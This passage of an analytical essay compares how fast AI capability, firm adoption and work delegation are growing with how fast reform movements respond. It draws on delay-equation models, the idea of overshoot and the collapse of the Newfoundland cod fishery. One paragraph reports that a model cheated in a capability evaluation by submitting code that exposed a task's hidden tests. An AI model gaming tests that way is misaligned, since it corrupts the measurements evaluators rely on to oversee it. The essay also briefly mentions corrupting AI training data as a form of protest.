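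Opponents of AI also need a more complicated result than a president's resignation, which happens on a single day. A regulation has to be drafted, withstand lobbying, pass a vote, survive possible lawsuits and be enforced for years. Kalin's three-year figure covers only the public campaign, not the earlier organizing or the later lawmaking, so it does not forecast how long opponents of AI will need. Most maximalist campaigns for democracy also took place under autocratic governments. Where people can vote and sue, they can win without mass protests, although wealthy companies can use the same elections and courts.

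Chenoweth and Kang's dataset is the closest match, but it would still miss some of the quickest reforms, such as those that followed Senator Kefauver's hearings and the scientists' campaign for rules on recombinant DNA, because neither effort involved a thousand protesters for more than a week. Its reform episodes also end in 2018 and range from wage disputes to racial justice, in countries with very different governments, so a general decline in concessions across them provides little evidence about the chances of a particular AI law. Experts polled by Apollo Surveys were more hopeful about climate protests. Nine in ten thought that nonviolent ones aimed at governments were at least somewhat effective, though they were giving an opinion about influence rather than counting laws.

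The advice to organize before going public probably applies to a movement for regulation, which also has to keep going after its first march and agree on which compromises to accept. But taking time to prepare is a bigger disadvantage when the problem is growing, because the technology will be more widely used by the time the public campaign starts.

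## Measurements of AI capability, adoption and delegation

How much a movement loses by taking time to prepare depends on how fast AI grows in the meantime. The length of software task that AI can complete doubles about every four months, while the share of US firms that use AI now takes about two years to double. The amount of work that OpenAI researchers hand to AI has been doubling every six weeks. Averaging these rates would make no sense because they measure different things: capability, adoption and delegation.

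### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

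p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b log t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which models usually finish much faster. The model has about an even chance of success across such tasks overall, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so they resembled a new hire more than someone who knew the project.

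*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates are shorter. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update gives about 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In a year, the horizon multiplies by 3.3 if it doubles every seven months and by eight if it doubles every four.

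The figures for the longest tasks are the least certain. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the task set contained few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update adds longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

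Models also cheat on capability tests. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's submissions included code that revealed a task's hidden tests. METR (2026) concluded that its estimate of the model's capability depended heavily on how it detected and scored runs that involved cheating.

A constant doubling time doesn't necessarily mean a constant rate of improvement, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks which take 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it doesn't explain the recent doublings, because leading models passed 30 minutes by early 2025. The forum essay *general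 capability and capabilities generally have no good y* goes further, arguing that benchmarks can show which model is better but not by how much, in which case no doubling time for capability means very much.

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. Models do less well when success requires judgment. METR asked some models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Four months is a reasonable estimate for software tasks with checkable answers, but not for law, teaching or management.

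### Firms and people that use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a national sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. The bureau then broadened the question to "any of its business functions", and the share rose to about 18%. Dror Poleg, who charts the series, warns against interpreting that last increase as growth in AI use.

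For a quantity that grows from A to B in t months, the doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln(B/A). On the old question, the share rose from 3.7% to 10% in 24 months, so the doubling time is 24 × 0.693 / ln(10/3.7), or about 17 months. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the share grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, which gives 16 months. On the broader question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026), which gives 8 × 0.693 / ln(22/18), or about 28 months. Because both percentages are rounded, the doubling time could be anywhere from 22 to 37 months.

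Growth in the share of firms using AI must eventually slow because the share can't exceed 100%, but the odds (the ratio of users to non-users) can keep growing. The odds doubled about every 16 months under the old survey question and every 22 months under the new one, so adoption seems to have slowed, unless the new wording explains the difference. If the odds keep doubling every 22 months, half of US firms will use AI by about the end of 2029 and 90% by 2035. That would leave more time than the capability figures suggest, but most of the reform movements with known dates took longer than nine years.

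Firms' plans suggest that AI use has changed little since the summer. In late 2025, slightly more than a fifth of firms planned to be using AI six months later, and by the second quarter of 2026 about 21% were using it, according to TechInformed. By that spring, 20% to 23% expected to be using it six months later (U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). If those expectations were also accurate, the share at the end of 2026 is still below a quarter.

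Counting every firm equally makes adoption look low, because most firms are small and small firms use AI less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Allen cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025. Part of the gap may come from staff who use chatbots without their employer having decided to adopt AI.

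OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, so the number doubled three times in 23 months. It reported 900 million in February 2026, so growth had probably slowed. Someone who asks for one recipe a week counts the same in these totals as a programmer who uses ChatGPT all day.

### Electricity, computers and the internet at the same age

| Technology | Start | Age when measured | Use in the United States |
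|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882, Edison's Pearl Street power station | 17 years | 3% of homes |
| Personal computer | 1981, IBM PC | 3 years | about 20% of adults |
| Internet | 1995, opened fully to commercial traffic | 2 years | about 20% of adults |
| Generative AI | 2022, ChatGPT | almost 2 years | about 39% of adults |

The electricity figure comes from Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), and the others from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). Newer technologies have generally spread faster. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them 45 years after their invention on average, and adopted recent ones sooner.

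The comparison favors AI, though, because a chatbot runs on a phone that its user already owns, whereas someone who wanted electric light in 1899 needed a power station nearby and wires in the walls. Bick and colleagues found that the use of generative AI at work had spread only about as fast as that of the personal computer. The measured speed also depends on the start date chosen, since researchers built neural networks in the 1950s.

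David's account of factories is more relevant to delegation. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Owners often began by replacing the steam engine with one large motor and keeping the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The big gains came when they gave every machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which most factories did long after electric motors were good enough.

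### How much work people hand to AI

The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), up from 27% a year earlier. This gives a doubling time of 21 months, close to the Census figures for adoption. The similarity is not surprising, because McKinsey asked whether companies were expanding their use of agents, not how much work the agents did. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on profits stayed at 37%.

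Anthropic reports a much faster change. It says the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. That is at least a 26-fold increase in six months, or a doubling time of under six weeks. This doubling time means little, however, because the share started near zero and can double fewer than two more times before reaching 100%. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it.

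OpenAI published similar data on 18 November. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, reports that agents' daily working time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that the rise began in May. By October, more than two-thirds of researchers had run at least four agents at once.

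Use of the agents grew much faster than their reliability. OpenAI estimates that in October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They handled 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of those to write code for running models. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the agents' actual improvement may be larger or smaller.

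| Measure | Change | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: METR's 50% time horizon | | recent trend | about 4 months |
| Adoption: US firms, old question | 3.7% to 10% | 24 months | 17 months |
| Adoption: US firms, broader question | 18% to 22% | 8 months | 28 months |
| Adoption: ChatGPT's weekly users | 100 million to 800 million | 23 months | 8 months |
| Delegation: large companies scaling agents | 27% to 40% | 12 months | 21 months |
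| Delegation: research that Claude "leads" | under 1% to 26% | 6 months | under 6 weeks |
| Delegation: agent workdays per OpenAI researcher | 0.5 to 5.7 | 5 months | 6 weeks |

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses this kind of company data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR relies on people new to the task, and an expert might be up to ten times faster. Even after dividing by ten, the benchmark estimates are still three or four times as long, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

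### "AI as Normal Technology" and the reply

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known argument for slow change in a 2025 essay. They distinguish between inventing better models, building useful products, and reorganizing work around those products. In their view, even rapid progress in models would take decades to transform the economy. They point out that although 39% of adults used generative AI in August 2024, they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

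Their argument is most persuasive where mistakes can do serious harm. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Hospitals, banks and courts have good reasons to introduce such systems slowly. The law often requires them to, and they can be sued if they don't. Much of what they need to know can be learned only by using a system on real people, which takes time however capable the model is. Self-driving car companies, for example, spent years learning from actual roads, and faster computers would not have shortened that time.

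One reply is that AI may remove some of these limits itself. Factory owners had to rebuild around the electric motor, but an AI agent can use the software and email that staff already use, and can write the code that connects it to a company's old systems. A new company can start with agents in most roles and take customers from an older rival whose habits slow its reorganization, so those habits may not delay change across the industry.

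AI companies already work under fewer of these limits than hospitals do. Their researchers need no licence, failed experiments rarely injure anyone, and management wants more delegation, which helps explain why delegation is growing fastest there. But even at OpenAI, agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so better access and enthusiastic managers had not made them reliable. A law requiring a doctor to sign prescriptions also remains in force until people change it, although companies could use AI to lobby for that.

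Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem right about medicine, courts and other regulated work for at least the next few years. Their case is much weaker for AI research and for office work that no law protects. If AI research speeds up enough, it could produce systems reliable enough to weaken the argument for caution elsewhere.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2050

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted on 10 November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). It defines this as roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. It also concerns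 what AI could do, and employers might still take years to use it.

Lifland had previously expected the superhuman researcher around 2030. The main reason for the change was a METR study of Anthropic, for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to higher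 spending and other inputs.

Even if METR is right, progress that has doubled in speed won't necessarily keep accelerating. In the basic model that Cunningham and colleagues use, AI progress speeds itself up without extra people or computing power only if

a + b × c > 1

The model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which is high when training an AI system to a given level of ability takes little computing power. A 1% gain in efficiency directly raises the flow of further improvements by a%, and a is usually below 1 because good ideas get harder to find. The same gain makes AI c% more capable, and each 1% rise in capability increases the flow of improvements by b%. The total effect is therefore a + bc. With invented values of 0.6 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.5 for c, the total is 0.8 and the acceleration fades. If better AI raised b to 1, the total would be 1.1 and progress would keep speeding up. But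 b could also fall if AI researchers had to wait for computing power, data or human judgment. The forecast therefore depends on how b changes, which can't be determined from a single estimate of today's speed.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, gets much later dates. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for the forecasters. The experts' answers therefore imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%).

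Different definitions explain little of this disagreement, because AI that could automate all white-collar work would come close to meeting the institute's definition. Timing explains some of it, since the institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before the METR study. Neither group has a perfect record. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert underestimates progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their group's AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes the METR study seriously but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He adds that a plan should not assume more time than that but should still work if the change takes longer, which is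 sensible advice for a movement too.

### Which speed matters for losing influence

Delegation probably matters most, because people lose influence when institutions stop needing their work and stop letting them decide. A powerful model that nobody uses doesn't reduce people's influence this way, and neither do millions of people asking a chatbot for help with letters. Capability matters indirectly, since employers can threaten workers with replacement during negotiations, before replacing anyone. Low capability protects people only partly, because institutions can also delegate work that AI does badly, as companies have long done with automated customer service.

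Delegation is harder to measure than capability or adoption. METR can test capability by giving every model the same tasks, and the Census Bureau can measure adoption by asking firms whether they use AI. To measure delegation, a researcher has to know what people did with the AI's output before it took effect. Suppose a bank's software decides which loans to refuse, and an officer who must approve each refusal signs 400 a day without reading them. The bank's records show 400 human decisions, although the software made all of them. Officers can check less and less over several years without the bank ever deciding to delegate.

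Companies also have reasons to keep such information private or present it selectively. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to keep useful information from competitors, while a high figure for delegation can impress investors. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish, among other things, the share of technical advances that AI produces. That would help, but AI research is unusual work, and comparable figures for hospitals, welfare offices or insurers would reveal more about most people's lives. A regular survey could ask how often staff read, change or reject an AI system's outputs before acting on them. If staff rejected 10% of outputs one year and 1% the next, either the system had improved or people had stopped checking, and an audit of a few hundred cases could show which.

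## Models of a response that arrives late

If a problem grows fast enough, a delayed response can fail no matter how strong it is. In the simplest mathematical model, the longest delay a response can tolerate is about 1.44 times the problem's doubling time, which is less than six months for a problem that doubles every four months. The model is too simple to forecast what will happen with AI, but it helps show when a delay only adds to the harm and when it makes the response fail.

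### A shower with a slow tap

Mathematicians often introduce delay with a shower. The water is too cold, so the bather turns up the heat, but the hotter water takes several seconds to travel through the pipe. The bather, still cold, turns the tap further and soon gets scalded. Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, writes this as

x′(t) = −k x(t − T)

Here x is how far the water is from the right temperature, x′ is how fast that gap is changing, T is the delay, and k is how strongly the bather reacts. The minus sign makes this negative feedback, a response that opposes the change that caused it. But the bather is reacting to the temperature from T seconds ago.

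The outcome depends on k multiplied by T:

| kT | What the temperature does |
|---|---|
| Below 1/e, about 0.37 | Approaches the right level without passing it |
| Between 1/e and π/2 | Passes it, then swings back and forth less and less |
| Above π/2, about 1.57 | Swings back and forth more and more |

Suppose the delay is 10 seconds and the water has been steadily 10 degrees too cold. If kT is 1, the water reaches the right temperature 10 seconds after the first change arrives. It keeps warming because some of the bather's earlier turns of the tap have not yet taken effect, and 10 seconds later it is 5 degrees too hot. The later swings are smaller. If kT is 2, the water gets 15 degrees too hot and then about 21 degrees too cold.

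Both thresholds can be derived by substituting a trial solution into the equation. A temperature that settles without swinging has the form x = e^(zt), where z is negative. Substituting this gives z = −k e^(−zT), or y e^(−y) = kT with y = −zT. The left side is at most 1/e, at y = 1, so no such solution exists once kT exceeds 1/e. For the upper threshold, the trial solution is a swing of constant size, x = cos(ωt). It satisfies the equation only if k = ω and the response runs a quarter of a cycle late, so that ωT = π/2. Then kT = π/2, and each full swing lasts four times the delay.

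A Stanford thesis, *Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations*, gives the same upper limit, taken from earlier work, and explains why an impatient bather fails. The temperature at the shower head isn't enough to predict the next few seconds, because they also depend on the water already in the pipe. Legislators have a similar problem if they react to today's harm and forget laws they have passed that are not yet in force.

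### Adding growth

Cold water doesn't get colder by itself, but the use of AI grows. Let x now be the amount by which a problem exceeds the level people would accept, and let it grow at rate r when nobody resists:

x′(t) = r x(t) − k x(t − T)

If k is smaller than r, the response is too weak to stop the growth. If k is too large, the response continues after the problem has gone and pushes x far below zero, where the growth term carries it further from zero. A workable k has to lie between these limits, which move closer together as the delay gets longer.

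N. D. Hayes worked out the exact condition in 1950. Nishiguchi (2021), in *Stability region and critical delay*, gives a new proof of it. In the notation used here, x returns to zero from any starting point only if

rT < 1 and r < k < θ / (T sin θ)

where θ is the number between 0 and π for which θ cos θ / sin θ equals rT. Without growth, r is zero, θ is π/2 and the upper limit on k is π/(2T), the same as for the shower. As rT approaches 1, θ shrinks to zero and both limits on k approach 1/T, so no workable value remains. Magpantay and Humphries (2017), in *Generalised Lyapunov-Razumikhin techniques for scalar state-dependent delay differential equations*, describe the same region, which narrows to a point at r = 1/T.

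The growth rate r equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time D, so the condition rT < 1 becomes

T < D / ln 2, or about 1.44 D

During a delay of that length, an unopposed problem grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The response becomes hard to get right well before the delay is that long. If the problem doubles every four months and the delay is 2.9 months, k can be anywhere from r to about 2.5 times r. With a delay of 5.2 months, the upper limit falls to 1.17 times r.

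| Doubling time | Example | Longest lag the model allows |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Agent work per OpenAI researcher | under 9 weeks |
| 4 months | Length of software tasks AI can do | 5.8 months |
| 28 months | Share of US firms using AI | 40 months |
| 17.3 years | | 25 years |

The 25 years in the last row is Bridgespan's average for major American policy advances. A campaign that slow could control only a problem that took more than about 17 years to double. The 1962 drug law came three years after Kefauver's first hearings, and a response that fast could control a problem that took more than 25 months to double. It would be just fast enough for the latest rate of AI adoption by firms, but far too slow for the growth in AI capability.

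### Why these limits are not forecasts

In the equation, "too little" gets worse by itself, just as "too much" does, but this is rarely true of AI. A hospital that delegates less to software than its patients would accept does not keep delegating less as a result. The model's case against an overly strong response therefore rests mostly on this symmetry, and a strict rule that came late could still bring x down.

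Laws also tend to stay in force after the problem shrinks, while the response in the equation fades as the problem does. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol several times after 1990 instead of relaxing it whenever the news improved. A lasting cap can work after a delay much longer than 1.44 doublings, as long as people can still undo what happened in the meantime. But they may not want to undo it if they have come to depend on it, as American farmers had come to depend on modified soybeans by the time opponents won a labelling law.

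Growth also slows as it nears a limit. In an example from Florida State University, a population with a ceiling and a delayed check on its growth settles into a regular cycle instead of swinging more and more widely. With a 25-year lag, AI adoption would level off before the rule arrived, long after nearly every firm had started using AI.

People can also respond to a forecast. If a law takes a year to pass and the problem doubles every four months, legislators can write the law for a problem eight times as large. In principle, a perfect forecast that also accounted for measures already on their way would cancel the effect of the delay. But forecasts of AI have often been wrong. If legislators expected the problem to double every seven months instead of four, they would design the law for less than half the problem's actual size.

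Another option is to slow growth. A rule that made firms test a system for several months before delegating decisions to it might raise the doubling time from four months to eight, which would double the tolerable lag to 11.5 months. In this equation, responding to how fast x is rising, as well as to its size, can also increase the tolerable lag, at most doubling it to about 2.9 doubling times.

Finally, a society's responses arrive at different times. A union might win a contract clause in one year, a city might pass a rule in three, and a national law might take ten. *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (2014) proves that a response spread over several delays is stable whenever a single response with the same average delay would be, so a calculation that uses only the average delay errs on the side of caution. However, the early responses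 have to provide some of the protection, and a small union contract does little to make up for a national law that is ten years away.

### Overshoot and the eroding limit

Overshoot means passing a limit because the correction comes too late. The idea became famous through *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. The report used a computer model called World3 to simulate population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution up to 2100. In the standard run, growth continued until resources ran short, and then industrial output and population fell sharply.

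*Beyond the Limits* (1992), a sequel to *The Limits to Growth* (1972), explains why some overshoots end in a few swings around the limit and others in collapse. Delay contributes to both, but collapse follows when exceeding the limit also lowers the limit itself.

Suppose a pasture can feed 100 sheep and a farmer keeps 130. If the grass always grows back, the farmer can wait a year to sell 30 sheep and lose little. But hungry sheep may eat the roots, and rain may then wash the soil away. After a year the pasture might feed only 60, so selling 30 sheep would have been enough at the start but would now leave 40 too many.

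Economists criticized World3 for leaving out negative feedback. Robert Solow pointed out that it had no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, recycle more and look for substitutes. Owners who expect scarcity also hold some back in advance. Researchers at the University of Sussex objected that the model let population and industry grow exponentially but let technology improve only in single steps. When they let technology improve steadily, the collapse came much later or not at all. The modellers replied that markets and inventions also take time to work.

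Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, found in 2008 that three decades of data had followed the standard run fairly closely. But the model's collapse still lay ahead, so the match is weak evidence about whether delay will cause one. The critics seem mostly right about resources like copper, which have owners and a price. A higher price can worsen depletion when nobody owns the resource, because it encourages people to take what is left.

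### The Newfoundland cod fishery

The northern cod off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland supported a fishery for almost five centuries. Until the 1950s, the annual catch rarely exceeded 300,000 tonnes. Then large trawlers arrived, mostly from Europe. They could fish far offshore in winter and freeze their catch on board.

| Year | Tonnes (approximate) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 800,000 caught | Catches peak |
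| 1978 | 140,000 caught | Canada has controlled waters out to 200 nautical miles since 1977 |
| 1988 | 270,000 caught | Canada's own fleet has expanded |
| 1989 | 235,000 allowed | Scientists had advised 125,000 |
| 1992 | | Moratorium |
| 2024 | 18,000 allowed | Moratorium ends |

Canada responded to the first overshoot by removing most foreign trawlers nine years after the peak, and the stock began to recover. But the government then encouraged Canadian companies and fishermen to expand, which gave more people a reason to oppose the next cut.

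Inshore fishermen, who worked from small boats near the coast, noticed during the 1980s that cod were becoming smaller and scarcer. Their association commissioned a review by three biologists at Memorial University, who concluded in 1986 that the government was overestimating the stock. The quota stayed at around 260,000 tonnes for two more years. The official estimates relied partly on how much cod offshore trawlers caught per hour, which remained high because the surviving fish gathered in dense groups and the crews were getting better at finding them.

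Government scientists sharply lowered their estimates early in 1989 and advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes. Ministers feared mass unemployment in fishing towns and allowed almost twice as much. In 1990, an independent panel under Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University, called for deep cuts, but the 1991 quota was still 190,000 tonnes.

On 2 July 1992 the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, announced a two-year closure of the fishery. By then the number of spawning cod had fallen to a tiny fraction of its level in the early 1960s. The closure put about 30,000 people out of work in a province of fewer than 600,000. Apart from some small inshore fisheries, it lasted 32 years. It ended in 2024, partly because a new assessment had lowered the threshold below which scientists consider the stock critically depleted.

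In the six years between the biologists' warning and the moratorium, fleets landed well over a million tonnes of cod. The delay mattered much more because each year of overfishing left fewer fish to breed, so the safe catch kept falling while the quota barely moved. A quota of 200,000 tonnes is a fifth of a million-tonne stock but half of a 400,000-tonne one. Scientists still disagree about how much unusually cold water and a shortage of capelin, the small fish that cod eat, added to the damage. Those conditions also help to explain why the cod recovered so slowly once the fishing stopped.

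The cod were a shared stock, so a company that left fish in the sea couldn't count on catching them later. Neither prices nor expert warnings protected the fishery, although both are supposed to act as negative feedback. The people who noticed the problem first had little say over the quota.

### If AI weakens the response

Gradual disempowerment would resemble the cod fishery more than the shower if people's ability to resist weakened as AI spread. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible". They also describe how the loss could begin before AI does much of the work. If people expect software to take over a profession, students stop training for it and employers stop teaching it. There may then be few people left who can provide human judgment when a law later requires it.

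The warning signs could also mislead. In a milder version of the scenario, the economy grows quickly and people stay fairly rich while their share of economic decisions shrinks. National income would then be a poor guide to people's influence, just as the trawlers' catch rates were a poor guide to the number of cod.

A small change to the growth model shows what erosion does. Let s be the share of decisions that institutions have handed to AI, and suppose the response gets weaker in proportion as that share grows:

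s′ = r s − k (1 − s) s

This version has no built-in delay, so one can test the effect of starting the response late. The response is stronger than the growth only while s, the share of decisions made by AI, is below 1 − r/k. If k is twice r, the threshold is 50%. A movement that starts when AI makes 40% of the decisions can then reverse the trend, while the same movement starting at 60% fails.

If s is 10% today, it reaches 50% after 2.3 doublings. The movement therefore has about five and a half years if s doubles every 28 months, or a little over nine months if it doubles every four. If the movement were 50% stronger, with k three times r instead of twice, the threshold would rise to 67%, but the movement would gain less than half a doubling. Starting a year earlier would gain it slightly more time than that, even if s doubles only every 28 months.

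These numbers are invented, and the threshold depends on an assumption that may be wrong. If the growth of delegation slows near 100% just as much as the response weakens, the threshold disappears, and a movement strong enough to win early can also win late. The threshold therefore requires AI to weaken unions or voters faster than its own spread naturally slows. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect this, such as competition that puts firms at a disadvantage if they keep people in charge, but no measurements.

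In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) add that societies could live with unresolved conflicts partly because failures unfolded over decades and often stayed local. They expect that with advanced AI, failures will no longer be so slow or so contained.

### Whether these scenarios underestimate resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment much as economists criticized World3. He examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many moderate harms from AI accumulate until society breaks down. He argues that every feedback in both accounts makes the danger worse, and that people in them mostly look on, although major technological changes in the past have often led to organized revolt.

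He gives the Luddites and the Swing Riots as examples. In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, English farm workers destroyed threshing machines that took away their winter work. He also points to the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, hunger strikes outside AI companies, and attempts to corrupt the data that AI systems learn from. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, so he thinks they may be better placed to organize than earlier victims of machinery. He expects some people to resist simply because AI restricts their choices, a response psychologists call reactance.

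Jedlička expects conflict between "AI-loyalists" and people who have lost work or autonomy, with different results in the United States, Europe and China. Employees and suppliers of AI companies would have reasons to defend AI, and people who grow attached to AI companions might join them. This conflict and its varied results make one smooth worldwide decline less plausible. They also mean that a country with early rules could show others that such rules are workable, as pioneer states have often done in America.

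Jedlička's claim that the scenarios contain only positive feedback is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, voting and regulation, and argue that AI would weaken them. Jedlička notes that they also briefly consider revolt and expect AI-assisted security forces to contain it. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the negative feedback would stay strong enough and come soon enough. Past revolts show that people resist, but not that their resistance would meet those two conditions.

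Those revolts also took place when employers and governments still needed large numbers of workers and soldiers. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing Riots were often short-lived. He may be conceding too much about the Swing Riots, in which farm workers broke threshing machines. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians he cites, judged this the most effective machine-breaking of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. But the machines had saved farmers little money while labour was so cheap, whereas AI may save employers a great deal.

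Jedlička acknowledges that the timing of upheavals is very hard to predict, that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power, and that societies that escaped earlier dangers may just have been lucky. He also accepts that disempowerment could proceed roughly as described for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. This is a large concession if the ability to resist erodes in the meantime, because an uprising after the threshold would fail.

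Jedlička's most useful idea is the "social singularity", a point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development before it arrives. In the delay model, the response would then start before the harm, and the lag could fall to zero or below. European opponents of modified crops came close to this when they obtained a halt within two years of the first big shipments. Expectations can also speed AI up, as Jedlička acknowledges. A government that expects a rival to build powerful AI may hurry to build it first, and a student who expects a profession to disappear may never enter it.

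Anticipation shortens the response lag only if it leads to a binding rule while institutions can still manage without AI. Canadian biologists warned about the cod in 1986, six years before the collapse, but the quota hardly changed.

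## Votes, polls and protests against AI since 2022

American opponents of AI have won binding rules within months, but most of those rules concern where companies can put data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On 7 April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, held what appears to be the first municipal vote prompted by a data centre (Katzenberger, 2026, *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America’s first anti-data center referendum*). Residents decided, by 66% to 34%, to give themselves a vote on large tax-incentive districts for developers (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). By 13 November, voters around the country had decided 47 measures and favoured limits in 46 of them (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

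| Date | Months since ChatGPT's release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | 0 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| May 2023 | 5 | Hollywood writers strike, partly over AI |
| August 2024 | 20 | The European Union's AI Act enters into force |
| Early 2025 | about 25 | Residents of Coweta County, Georgia, organize against a data centre |
| 7 April 2026 | 40 | Port Washington votes |
| May 2026 | 41 | Denver and Minneapolis pause new data centres |
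| 14 July 2026 | 43 | New York's governor orders a statewide pause |
| 18 July 2026 | 43 | 142 protests in 42 states |
| 3 November 2026 | 47 | Voters decide 41 local measures in ten states |
| 1 December 2026 | 48 | Clarksville, Arkansas, votes in favour of a project |

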